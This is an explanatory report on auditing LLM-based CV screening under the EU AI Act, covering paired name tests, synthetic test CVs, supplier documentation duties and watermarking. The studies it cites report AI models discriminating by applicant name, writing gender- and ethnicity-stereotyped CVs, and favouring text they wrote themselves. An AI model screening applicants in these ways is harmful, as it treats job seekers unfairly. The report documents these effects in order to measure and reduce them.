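The simplest way to use the dataset is to score the 270 gender CVs with a ranker and compare the results for women and men. A gap would be hard to interpret, because the CVs also differ in degrees, jobs and skills. The CVs have no names and do not come in matched pairs, so a tester has to create the pairs to isolate the effect of group membership.

To do this, the tester copies each CV and adds a different signal to each copy. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) illustrates this with names common in a particular group, and with an award or role in an organisation that hints at membership. The original CV should be neutral. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 neutral CVs for Singapore and found that languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped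 to reveal gender. The FINDHR CVs can list these details among a person's skills, so a tester would have to check each CV first.

Suppose a provider makes 100 pairs of sales CVs. In each pair, version A has a typical Spanish name and version B a typical Moroccan one. The ranker scores every CV separately and shortlists those above a fixed score.

| | B shortlisted | B not shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
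| **A shortlisted** | 20 pairs | 20 pairs |
| **A not shortlisted** | 8 pairs | 52 pairs |

The ranker shortlists 40% of the A versions and 28% of the B versions. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the 28 pairs in which the outcomes differ. If the ranker had no overall preference, these should split roughly 14 to 14. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

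(20 − 8)² / (20 + 8) = 144 / 28 ≈ 5.1

This gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a ranker with no overall preference would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses a more cautious version that subtracts one from the difference before squaring it, which here gives about 4.3 and a p-value of about 0.04. Both results pass the usual 5% threshold, but a closer case could pass under one formula and fail under the other, so the tester should choose the formula beforehand.

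The result is good evidence that this ranker puts CVs with the Moroccan names at a disadvantage. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the 12-point gap runs from about 2 to 22 points. The result applies only to these names, this type of job and this shortlisting threshold. A different Moroccan name might suggest a different social class. Like any test that changes only names, this one can miss indirect discrimination.

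A non-significant result would not show that the ranker ignores names, either. If the 28 pairs had split 14 to 14, the shortlisting rates would be equal and the statistic would be zero, but 28 candidates would still have had different outcomes under different names. The tester could score identical CVs twice to find out whether the names or randomness caused those differences.

If the ranker is fair and the tests are independent, a provider that checks seven characteristics at the 5% level has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. An auditor therefore needs to see every test the provider ran, including those with no significant result.

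Some biases are too small to detect with 100 pairs of applicants. Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented American applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured names associated with White applicants by 2.1 percentage points, but its decisions on the two applicants differed in only 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, a test of 100 pairs would leave about six to analyse.

Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points, and none significantly favoured White applicants. A provider that replaces the model in its ranker therefore can't rely on earlier bias tests, even to predict which group the new one will disadvantage.

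### Stereotypes in CVs written by language models

Many providers will have a language model write their test CVs, because that is far cheaper than a donation campaign. If the model also chooses the careers, the stereotypes can be blatant. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned the job of engineer to 95.2% of the people with male names, and Llama 3.1 70B assigned the job of monk to 20% of those with Asian names. These models are old, but a provider can easily run the same count on a current one.

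Fixing the qualifications in advance prevents this but leaves subtler differences. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) cite the FINDHR dataset but made their own German CVs from 30 anonymous profiles supplied by a job-matching company. They combined each profile with 40 German and Turkish names and had several language models write the CVs. Then they removed the names, made gendered job titles neutral and trained a simple classifier to guess the gender of the original name.

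The classifier was right 83% of the time for CVs by GPT-4o-mini and 88% for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50% for guessing. It relied largely on choices between near-synonyms. The models used *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker, more often for women, and Gemini used *Profi* more often for men. Leininger and colleagues found no consistent tendency to describe men as assertive and women as caring. The classifier could hardly distinguish German from Turkish names.

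These differences can make a paired test unreliable, though they don't prove that a ranker would discriminate. If a provider asks a model for Anna's CV and then for Thomas's, the two versions will differ in wording as well as name, and a gap in their scores could come from either. The provider should generate one CV and change only the name. An auditor can check this by comparing the two texts word for word.

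### Screeners that favour their own writing

A language model that screens CVs may also favour text it wrote itself. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 human-written CVs and had language models rewrite the summary at the top. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After adjustment for writing quality, the larger models chose their own roughly 84% to 91% of the time. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries.

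The effect seems much smaller when the screener is given a whole application. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidates and nine of them score the applications from 1 to 10. When the screeners were given only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points on average. Adding the CV reduced the largest average advantage to 0.12 points. With the CV included, the strongest self-preference was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none. Even so, in the worst combination, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places solely because of the choice of writing model.

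Xu and colleagues tested short summaries in a forced choice between two versions, which probably exaggerates the effect on a full CV. Pagan and colleagues tested cover letters, so neither experiment measures how a screener treats an entire CV that it wrote.

Self-preference matters less in a paired test, because the same model wrote both versions. It could still hide bias by raising all the scores enough that both versions pass. The risk is greater when a provider mixes real and synthetic CVs. Suppose a provider has 300 real applications from the majority and 40 from a minority, and uses a language model to write another 260 for the minority. If the ranker uses the same model, it may favour the synthetic CVs for their style, and the provider could conclude that a biased ranker is fair.

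The FINDHR CVs largely avoid this problem because no language model wrote them. A provider that uses model-written CVs can reduce the problem by generating both groups' CVs in the same way, with a different model from the ranker's. It should also record which model wrote each CV, since an auditor could not reliably work that out from the text.

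## Recruitment systems built on another company's language model

A company that sells recruitment software can send each CV to a language model run by a larger company, with instructions to compare it with the job description and return a score. The recruitment company is still the provider of the high-risk system under the AI Act, so it has to show that the system complies. Punzi and colleagues worked out what evidence this would take and found that the model's supplier holds some of it and may not have to share it. The same problem arises when the supplier's model writes synthetic CVs, and the recruitment company's rights are even less clear in that case.

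### A recruitment system in five stages

The researchers, from three universities in Pisa, worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The recruitment system they analyse is only a design. It relies on another company's general-purpose model, which the bank would not train further.

The software first parses the CVs and the job description, extracting facts such as job titles, dates and qualifications from the text. It then converts each document into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In the third stage it scores each applicant, and in the fourth it ranks them and draws up a shortlist. A human resources professional makes the final decision.

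A common score is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The software multiplies the matching entries, adds up the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the job description is (3, 4) and a CV is (4, 3), the score is:

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24 / 25 = 0.96

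A CV at (5, 0) would score only 0.60. Anyone who has the vectors can repeat this calculation. It is much harder to explain why a CV is at (4, 3), because the entries rarely correspond to anything a recruiter would recognise.

Older screening software counted weighted keywords, a method that Punzi and colleagues describe as comparatively transparent but poor at capturing meaning. A newer option is to have a language model read both documents and return a score, so one request replaces the first three stages. This is convenient, but it removes the intermediate results. If a nurse's score is too low, nobody can look up whether the software failed to extract her diploma or extracted it and gave it little weight.

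### 94 requirements and 488 questions

Punzi and colleagues wrote a free toolkit for systems of this kind, called HR-RAI (High Risk – Responsible Artificial Intelligence). They divided Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, into 94 checklist items and wrote 488 questions about them, with between one and 22 questions per item. Developers answer with evidence such as test results and risk analyses, and compliance staff use this evidence to assess whether the system satisfies every item.

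The questions are specific to recruitment, so they are more useful to a developer than the articles alone. One question is whether the test CVs reflect differences in how applicants present themselves, including their use of AI tools. Another is what happens to applications the software has already processed when someone stops it because of a malfunction.

Few of the questions have a pass mark. For example, the provider must consider whether its test sample is large enough for statistically significant results, including for separate groups, but the toolkit sets no minimum size. The provider also chooses its own accuracy threshold. Since a careless company could answer all 488 questions, an outsider would have to read the evidence to tell it from a careful one.

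The toolkit also lacks an empirical trial. Punzi and colleagues leave user studies and consultation with applicants and civil society organisations to future research. It would be useful to know how long a company of twenty people takes to answer the questions, and whether two teams assessing the same system reach the same conclusion.

The questions on sensitive data are already out of date because they follow the old Article 10(5) instead of Article 4a. Most only need a new article number, but none covers tests by employers.

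### One score, several questions

Punzi and colleagues illustrate the toolkit with the matching score. Suppose the bank's system gives an applicant for a mortgage adviser job 71 out of 100.

For Article 9, on risk management, the developers would identify the score's known risks, especially discrimination. They could support this by scoring invented applicants with varied profiles. For Article 10, they would state which parts of a CV they assume predict good performance, and attach the model's instructions and the results of ablation tests. For Annex IV, they would explain how the system produces the score of 71 and whether they can see the whole computation. They can't if the model is closed, so the suggested evidence includes the supplier's model card, a short document on the model's uses, tests and limits.

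Article 12 covers logs, so the developers would decide which logged patterns count as a warning, such as repeated rejection of applicants from one linguistic background. They could set an alert to trigger when the gap between groups passes a limit. Under Article 13, the instructions for use would describe which languages and groups the test CVs covered.

Article 14 requires that recruiters can interpret a score such as 71. One of the toolkit's questions is how recruiters learn that two applicants' scores are too close to separate. If the model gives the same CV anything from 67 to 75 on repeated runs, an applicant with 71 isn't meaningfully ahead of one with 69, but a ranked list still places the first applicant higher.

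Under Article 15, the developers would consider errors that start in another company's system. For example, the supplier might update its model, after which the same CV gets a different score. The bank could detect this by scoring a fixed set of CVs every day, but it would depend on the supplier to find out what had changed.

The bank can produce most of this evidence itself by running the system and measuring the results. It needs the supplier to provide any evidence about how the model came to behave as it does.

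### Two files about the same model

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53*, the supplier of a general-purpose model must prepare two sets of information. The AI Office and national authorities can request the fuller set, which follows Annex XI. Companies that intend to integrate the model into their own AI systems receive the information listed in Annex XII.

*Annex XI* and *Annex XII* differ most on data. *Annex XII* entitles customers to know the type and provenance of the training data and how it was curated. *Annex XI* entitles authorities to the same information, plus the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics, how the supplier obtained and selected them, and how it detects unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. Authorities also learn about the training process and the reasons for the main design choices.

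A supplier might tell its customers that it used "public web pages, licensed books and synthetic text, filtered to remove duplicates and harmful content". This arguably covers type, provenance and curation. Compliance software could confirm that the entry is complete, but the bank still would not know how many CVs the training text contained or which countries they came from.

Annex XII entitles customers to a few technical details that Annex XI omits, such as the maximum length of text the model can process. Punzi and colleagues call Annex XII a strict subset of Annex XI, which isn't quite right overall but does hold for the information about data.

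Annex XII sets only a minimum for the information that suppliers must give customers. Article 53 also requires this information to give customers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and to enable them to comply with the Act. A recruitment company could argue that it needs the supplier's own bias results for this purpose. The supplier could reply that the same provision protects trade secrets, and that Recital 101 calls only for "proportionate transparency measures". Either side could win the dispute.

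An authority that investigates the bank could obtain the Annex XI file and learn more about the bank's model than the bank knows, but confidentiality rules would restrict what the authority could pass on. The file would describe the training data but not include them.

Suppliers must also publish a summary of the training content. According to the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, this duty covers open-source models too, and one of its aims is transparency about copyrighted text. The summary is therefore more likely to help a newspaper find out that a supplier used its articles than a bank find out why a model associates nursing with women.

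Under the voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, signatories commit to documenting their models and giving relevant information to customers and, on request, to the AI Office. Punzi and colleagues find that the code's standard form largely keeps to the two annexes, so customers still get the shorter version. A supplier that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Signing has limited legal effect, because a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union states that the codes grant no presumption of conformity.

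### The written agreement

Article 25(4) is the Act's main remedy for missing information. It covers third parties that supply an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process "used or integrated in" a high-risk system, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. The supplier and the provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The Omnibus added "AI model" to this list, making clear that the paragraph covers models. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the changes to Article 25 first appeared in the final negotiations.

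The supplier's duty to share information, like the other high-risk duties, begins in December 2027 for hiring systems. A provider that wants to sell a compliant system that month needs the information well before then. Until the duty starts, the provider has to rely on Article 53 and its own bargaining power to get it.

The paragraph doesn't specify what an agreement must contain. A supplier could offer just a link to its public documentation, and the provider would have to argue that this is too little. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, but it had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote their study. They mention other templates, including clauses drafted with the Commission's support for public bodies that buy AI. A large bank might persuade a supplier to accept such clauses, but a small software company probably couldn't.

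The provider may not have a contract with the model's developer, for instance if it rents the model through a cloud company. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes that each company get information from its direct supplier, which would then ask its own supplier. This is more practical than expecting a recruitment company to track down everyone involved. But Article 25(4) mentions only the provider and its suppliers, so it is unclear what a developer further up the chain would owe the cloud company.

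A different rule applies when someone turns a general AI system into a hiring tool. An employer that sets up an AI office assistant to rank applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1). Under the amended Article 25(2), the assistant's original provider must then supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing, where relevant. These duties are far more concrete than those in Article 25(4). However, the original provider can avoid them by clearly specifying that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system, and many providers will presumably do so in their terms of use. Article 25(4) has no such opt-out, though Schnurr thinks it should have one.

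### Why suppliers hold back

Suppliers have some good reasons to limit what they disclose. Schnurr gives several, in a paper from a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Source code and model weights are valuable secrets, and competitors could exploit performance figures. Attackers could use details of a model's vulnerabilities. A supplier with many customers may also receive many speculative requests, which would delay its answers to legitimate ones. If the duties seem too open-ended, a supplier may refuse to serve high-risk sectors at all, and small recruitment companies would suffer most because they can't build a comparable model.

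These reasons are much stronger for some kinds of information than for others. A full list of training sources could help a rival, whereas advance notice of a new version would give away little. The results of a bias test on CVs might embarrass the supplier but would hardly let anyone copy the model. Schnurr also suggests that a provider should be able to ask for more information when the supplier's product has more influence on the system's risks. A language model that produces the matching score has about as much influence on those risks as a component can have.

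Schnurr suggests disclosing the most sensitive information to an authority or a trusted third party instead of the customer. For example, an independent examiner could search the training text for a published set of test CVs and tell the bank only whether the set was there. The bank needs to know this because a model usually does better on a test it has trained on than on new material. Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for either arrangement, but a provider and supplier could agree in their contract to use an examiner.

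Article 25(5) of the Act protects trade secrets, but it refers to "Paragraphs 2 and 3", although paragraph 3 concerns product manufacturers and the written agreements with suppliers are in paragraph 4. This looks like a drafting error, and the Omnibus left it in place. It gives providers little basis for demanding suppliers' trade secrets, since Recital 88 and general trade secret law also protect them.

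### When the bought model writes the CVs

Suppose the bank has a closed language model write 3,000 CVs of mortgage advisers to test its ranker. The toolkit partly covers this case. A provider that adds synthetic data to its test set must describe the procedure in detail. If it used another company's model to help prepare the data, it must also consider whether the model introduced errors or bias, and what documentation it has obtained from the supplier. The questions about the scoring model's version, instructions, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the output varies, also apply to a generator.

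The toolkit doesn't cover synthetic training data, because the bank in the study doesn't train a model. Punzi and colleagues mark Annex IV's datasheets on training data as not applicable. A provider that trains a ranker on synthetic CVs would need extra questions, such as who decided which of the invented advisers were suitable.

The bank's generation record could include every instruction, setting, date and version name, and every CV, including the discarded ones. The bank should save all this as it generates the CVs because, according to Schnurr, customers who access a model over the internet typically can't see the supplier's logs. The bank can't record the text the model was trained on.

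Many audits don't need that information. An auditor can check whether the test set includes enough women, or enough people with foreign diplomas, by counting them. The training text matters more when the auditor needs to know whether a test is independent. If the generator and the scoring model both learned from the same collection of sample CVs, the synthetic CVs may resemble the ones the scoring model scores most accurately. The measured accuracy would then be too high, and the auditor couldn't find the reason in the bank's records.

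Even the supplier may not know exactly where the patterns in the generator's output come from. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), notes that models increasingly build on each other's outputs. A generator may therefore have learned partly from text written by the model of a competitor that keeps its sources secret.

### Is a generator "used or integrated in" the system?

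Article 25(4) would help the bank only if the generator is "used or integrated in" the hiring system. A generator that ran for one weekend, before the ranker was finished, may not meet that condition.

The narrow reading relies on the word "in". The ranker contains no part of the generator and would keep working without it. A later sentence in the same paragraph, on model contract terms, uses a broader phrase to cover tools and services "used for or integrated into" high-risk systems, so the legislators may have chosen the narrower phrase deliberately. Schnurr points out that Recital 88 refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system", and would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning that system. Without some limit, rules meant for high-risk AI could extend to every company whose software was used to build it.

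The broad reading also draws on *Recital 88 Written agreement on the provision of information*, whose listed purposes include training, retraining, testing and evaluating models. Synthetic CVs are used for these purposes. Article 25(4) aims to let the provider comply with all its obligations, including documenting where its data originated. The difference between the two phrases may also mean little, since the European Commission's *Recital 90* describes the same model contract terms with the words "used or integrated in". The drafters apparently treated the phrases as equivalent.

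The broad reading seems somewhat stronger, mainly because the recital mentions training and testing. This reading need not burden every software company, since a supplier owes only necessary information and a spreadsheet maker would have almost none to give. But a recital can't extend an article beyond its wording, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on the question. The Commission is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, which may address it.

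If the narrow reading is right, the bank could also lose its rights under Article 53. Suppliers owe the Annex XII information to companies that intend to integrate the model into their AI systems, and a company that only has the model write CVs arguably doesn't integrate it into anything. It might then be entitled only to the public summary. A bank that used the same model for scoring would receive the information anyway, so the narrow reading would most affect a provider that follows good testing practice and has a different model write the CVs.

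Buying finished synthetic CVs raises a similar problem, because Article 25(4) doesn't list data among the things a third party might supply. A dataset might count as a component. Schnurr assumes that the paragraph covers data suppliers and proposes that they share their quality checks, known gaps and bias assessments.

### Closed and open-weight generators

A provider can avoid some of these difficulties by using an open-weight model. Anyone can download the weights of such a model (the numbers that determine its output) and run the model on their own computers.

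| What an auditor might want | Closed model on the supplier's computers | Open-weight model with a saved copy |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions, settings and discarded CVs | Yes, if the provider kept them | Yes, if the provider kept them |
| Proof of which version wrote the CVs | Mostly the supplier's word | Yes, by comparing the saved file with the published one |
| The same CVs generated again | Unlikely, and impossible once the supplier retires the version | Usually, with the same settings, random seed, software and hardware |
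| How likely the model was to choose a man's name | An estimate from many requests, or exact figures if the supplier provides them | Yes, by calculating it |
| The model's internal workings | No | Yes, though they are hard to interpret |
| The training text | No | No, unless the developer published it separately |

Open weights don't reveal the training text because of how training works. The developer's software gives the model a passage, measures how badly it predicts the next word, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error:

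new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how the error changes as that weight changes, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. The published file contains only the weights that result from a very large number of these steps. If a weight rose from 0.10 to 0.13, the steps might have been +0.05 and −0.02, or +0.01 and +0.02, and no one could tell which from the file.

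The model file is also far too small to hold the training text. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. If its developer trained it on 15 trillion word fragments of about four bytes each, the text would take up 60,000 gigabytes.

An auditor can sometimes get a model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which is good evidence that the training text contained it. A failed attempt is only weak evidence that the passage was absent, because models memorise only a small part of what they train on. This method also cannot show what share of the CVs in the training text described women.

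Open-weight models may come with less documentation than closed ones. Article 53(2) exempts a developer from the documentation requirements in both annexes if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm.

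Article 25(4) exempts most free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models, so in theory the developer of an open-weight model must still have a written agreement with the bank. In practice, the developer probably doesn't know the bank is using its model. For other open-source tools, such as a free statistical CV generator, Recital 89 only encourages developers to publish model cards and data sheets.

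An open-weight generator is still easier to audit, because an auditor can run it again, which is more useful than reading a general description of its training data. Punzi and colleagues cite studies in which closed models performed better, which helps explain why companies choose them. That advantage matters more for scoring applicants than for writing a believable CV for a mortgage adviser. A provider could therefore score applicants with a closed model, generate its test CVs with an open one, and give an auditor the CVs and a copy of the model that generated them.

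## Marking synthetic CVs as machine-made

A provider's synthetic CVs may have to carry a machine-readable mark, whichever model writes them. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires such marks on AI-generated content so that people can tell it from other content, which is meant to limit deception and fraud. The rule fits training data awkwardly. In *Transparency as Architecture*, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) argue that a durable mark can spoil data for training, while a fragile one disappears in ordinary processing.

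### Who has to mark, and since when

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking account of the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

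The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. According to the legal news site Conventus Law, the Digital Omnibus added Article 111(4), which gives systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marking rule therefore applies to a CV generator at least a year before the high-risk duties apply to the ranker that uses its CVs. CVs generated before 2 August 2026 need no mark, so a provider can keep using an unmarked set generated in June 2026.

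The duty falls on the provider of the generator. A recruitment company that asks a commercial chatbot for 3,000 CVs can leave the marking to the chatbot's provider. If the company builds its own generator on another company's model and uses it under its own name, it becomes the provider and must ensure that the CVs are marked. It may rely on the model developer's marking, but it remains responsible for the result.

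Open-weight models make marking harder. Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to weights alone, so a developer who releases only the weights need not build in a watermark. The company that turns the weights into a CV generator has to add one, because the Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover Article 50. A program that only fills in templates using hand-written rules probably isn't an AI system, so its CVs would need no mark.

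### Tables, and data that stay in the company

Synthetic applicants often come as rows in a table. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define text as characters or numbers in a sequence that people can read and interpret. A row such as "age 30–39, nursing diploma, 8 years, invited" probably qualifies. A file of vectors does not, because people can't interpret the several hundred decimals that represent each applicant. The guidelines also exclude short sequences, such as single words and data labels. The generator's output is the whole table, which may describe 20,000 people, although a provider could argue that each cell is a short sequence.

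The marking duty in Article 50(2) also covers unpublished content, but the European Commission excludes output that passes only between machines, without any exposure to humans. A generator that feeds CVs straight into a ranker's training would qualify for this exclusion. The exclusion ends when somebody reads the CVs, so a provider that has recruiters check the labels, which is good practice, may become subject to the marking duty.

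A narrow exemption also covers internal business use. The output must be strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations may see it, and the company must neither intend to share it outside nor leave it open to foreseeable misuse. Test CVs on a restricted server could meet the conditions on access. It is doubtful that an invented nurse's CV is "strictly technical", although the European Commission gives intermediate production steps as an example. A provider that sold the dataset, or planned to give it to an outside auditor, would lose the exemption.

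Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development before an AI system goes on the market or into service. This helps a company that is still developing its generator, but less clearly helps one that uses a finished generator to develop a ranker. A commercial chatbot is already on the market, so its provider has to mark the CVs whatever the customer wants them for.

### How a watermark hides in the wording

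A PDF can carry a mark in its metadata, but plain text can carry one only in its choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that later work often builds on. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" tokens and the rest, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can reconstruct the green lists and count how many green tokens the text contains.

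Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and a CV has 200 tokens. Unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1. If the detector finds 130, the excess is

(130 − 100) / 7.1 ≈ 4.2 standard deviations

which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts.

Suppose somebody then paraphrases the CV, leaving only 80 tokens in their original context. If 65% of those are still green, they contribute 52 green tokens. About half of the other 120 are green by chance, which adds about 60. The total falls to about 112, which roughly one in 20 unmarked texts would match or exceed.

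Parsing does more damage to the mark, because recruitment software that turns a CV into fields keeps "staff nurse", "2017" and "2021" and discards the sentences around them. The detector needs a run of text to count, in the order the model wrote it. If the parser copies a long job description unchanged, the mark may survive there. Even before parsing, CVs are hard to mark because the model has little choice of wording when it writes a date or the name of a diploma.

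Tables need a different technique. *MUSE* (2025) describes one in which the generator draws several candidate samples and a secret rule selects which to keep. This selection marks the data without changing any values afterwards. In the paper's experiments, the method caused negligible distortion.

### What the code of practice asks for

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how providers can comply. The code is voluntary, but the European Commission has accepted it as adequate and reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. Providers that don't sign must show that their own methods are good enough.

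Signatories mark text in a format such as PDF, Word or HTML with both digitally signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. That includes most full CVs but not a two-line candidate summary.

Under the code, marking should withstand operations such as paraphrasing, word substitution, and translation into another language and back, as far as technically feasible. Bontcheva and colleagues concede that watermarks may be less reliable in free-form text, and they let providers restrict the detector to verified experts. The list of such experts includes market surveillance authorities and independent researchers but not commercial auditors. The list is open-ended, but an auditor hired by an employer might have to argue for access.

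### Must people be able to see the mark?

Schmitt and colleagues read Article 50(2) as requiring two marks, one that people understand and one that machines can read. Much of the conflict they describe depends on this reading, since a visible notice in every CV would interfere with training.

The paragraph's wording doesn't support it. It requires a machine-readable format and output that is "detectable" as artificial. In guidelines published four months after the paper, the European Commission states that the marking duty is limited to machine-readable marks. People need only be able to understand the detector's result when they check a text.

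Article 50(4) requires whoever uses the generator to label deepfakes visibly, as well as text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A CV in a test set is neither. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers only images, audio and video, although Schmitt and colleagues suggest that synthetic data closely imitating real objects could also count. The duty could matter for an invented CV with a generated portrait, or for a synthetic video interview. Even then, the European Commission considers what the intended audience expects, and testers who know that the applicants are invented are unlikely to be deceived.

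### When a mark becomes a feature

Schmitt and colleagues worry that a ranker may learn the machine-readable watermark instead of the content. They offer no experiment to test this, and most of their examples of how marks can be damaged, such as compression and cropping, come from images.

Whether learning the watermark helps a ranker predict suitability depends on how the provider mixes its training data. It doesn't help if every training CV carries the same watermark. But suppose a provider has 5,000 real CVs, 2,000 of them labelled suitable, and adds 5,000 watermarked synthetic CVs, 4,000 of them suitable, because it was short of good examples. A watermarked CV is then twice as likely to be suitable as a real one, and a ranker sensitive enough to detect the watermark could use it as a shortcut.

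This would carry over into real hiring, because applicants who have a chatbot write their CVs may submit text with the same watermark, and the ranker would score them higher for it. The provider can avoid the problem by giving both sources the same share of suitable candidates. To test for the problem, it can also generate several hundred CVs with the watermark and several hundred without it, from the same profiles, and compare the average scores.

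Language models can pick up traces of a watermark from their training text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) introduced the term "radioactive" for text that leaves such traces. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis, reports that the traces were detectable with high confidence (p < 0.00001) even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. According to *Leave No TRACE* (2025), models learn the watermark mainly at points where several next words are about equally plausible. In a CV, they would therefore learn it more from the personal summary than from the list of employers.

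The watermark's traces need not harm a model trained on marked text. *TextSeal* (2026) trained "student" models on another model's worked solutions and measured how many problems they solved. Students trained on unmarked text scored 78.8%, while those trained on text with one of three watermarks scored 81.0%, 78.8% and 77.7%. This is mildly reassuring, but the watermark gave the students no hint about the right answer, and none of these experiments tested a CV ranker.

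A watermark can pass from one model to another through scores alone. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), student models acquired a watermark that the researchers had embedded in an evaluator's ratings of their answers, although the students never saw the evaluator's own text. The watermark was still detectable after further training. If a language model labels a provider's CVs, cleaning the CVs may therefore not remove every mark, since the labels may carry one. The evidence on how long marks last is mixed, though. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models could lose a learned watermark after training on normal text.

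### Two versions of one dataset

Schmitt and colleagues propose that the generator's provider offer each dataset in two versions. The version for people would carry a mark they can recognise. The provider would remove any marks that an AI system could detect from the version used for training.

This approach is nearly the reverse of what Article 50(2) requires. The training version lacks the required machine-readable mark, and a visible label alone would not be enough for the other version. The training version is lawful without the mark only if an exclusion applies, most plausibly the one for data that pass between machines, which would mean that nobody may read it.

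A statistical watermark cannot be removed without changing the text, because it consists of the choice of words. To get an unmarked version, the provider has to paraphrase the CVs or generate them again with the watermark off. The marked and unmarked sets therefore contain different CVs. An auditor might find that 12% of the marked CVs mention a career break, while 7% of the CVs used to train the ranker do.

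The proposal works much better with metadata, because the provider can strip the metadata without changing the text. A person can then check one version and know what is in the other. The code directs signatories to prohibit customers from intentionally removing metadata marks, with an exception for legitimate processing, including research and security audits. Preparing training data in good faith arguably falls under this exception. The code has no matching prohibition on removing watermarks, though it does ban offering tools designed to defeat marking.

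### A signature beside the data

Signed metadata can be kept outside the CVs. For each of the 10,000 CVs, the provider can compute a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even a comma. It then lists the hashes in a separate file, adds the date and the generator's name, and signs the file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether the CVs have changed. The ranker never reads this file, so it can't learn from it.

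| | Watermark in the wording | Signed file beside the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the CVs without the file | Survives | Lost |
| Someone paraphrases the CVs | Weakened or lost | No longer matches |
| Software parses the CVs into fields | Mostly lost | Matches only the originals |
| The ranker could learn it | Possibly | No |
| It can name the model version and date | Rarely in practice | Yes, if the signer includes them |

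The signed file is the more useful of the two to an auditor, who could use it to establish whether the CVs a provider hands over in 2029 are those it generated in 2027. If the supplier of a closed model signs the output, the signature is also better evidence of which model version wrote the CVs than the provider's own notes. The code requires signatories to time-stamp the metadata they sign wherever the time is available to the system. It only encourages them to record the names of the system and the company, and it leaves the model version optional. The European Commission confirms that providers need not keep a full history of the content. A separate file would not replace the watermark where Article 50(2) applies, because the code accepts metadata alone only for certain closed products.

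A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. If the provider signs a false date or leaves out 4,000 discarded CVs, the signature will still be valid.

### What a mark tells an auditor

Suppose a provider claims that it tested its ranker on 500 real CVs, and an authority checks them with the watermark detector for the text-generating model the provider uses. If humans wrote all 500, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about five. If it flags 300, the authority has good reason to question the claim. But this would not prove that the provider lied, because real applicants also use chatbots, and a watermarked CV may still describe a real person.

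Finding no mark proves even less, because the CVs may date from before August 2026, come from templates or an exempt generator, or have lost their marks in parsing. The authority may also have used the wrong detector. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, and until then an auditor may have to try them one by one.

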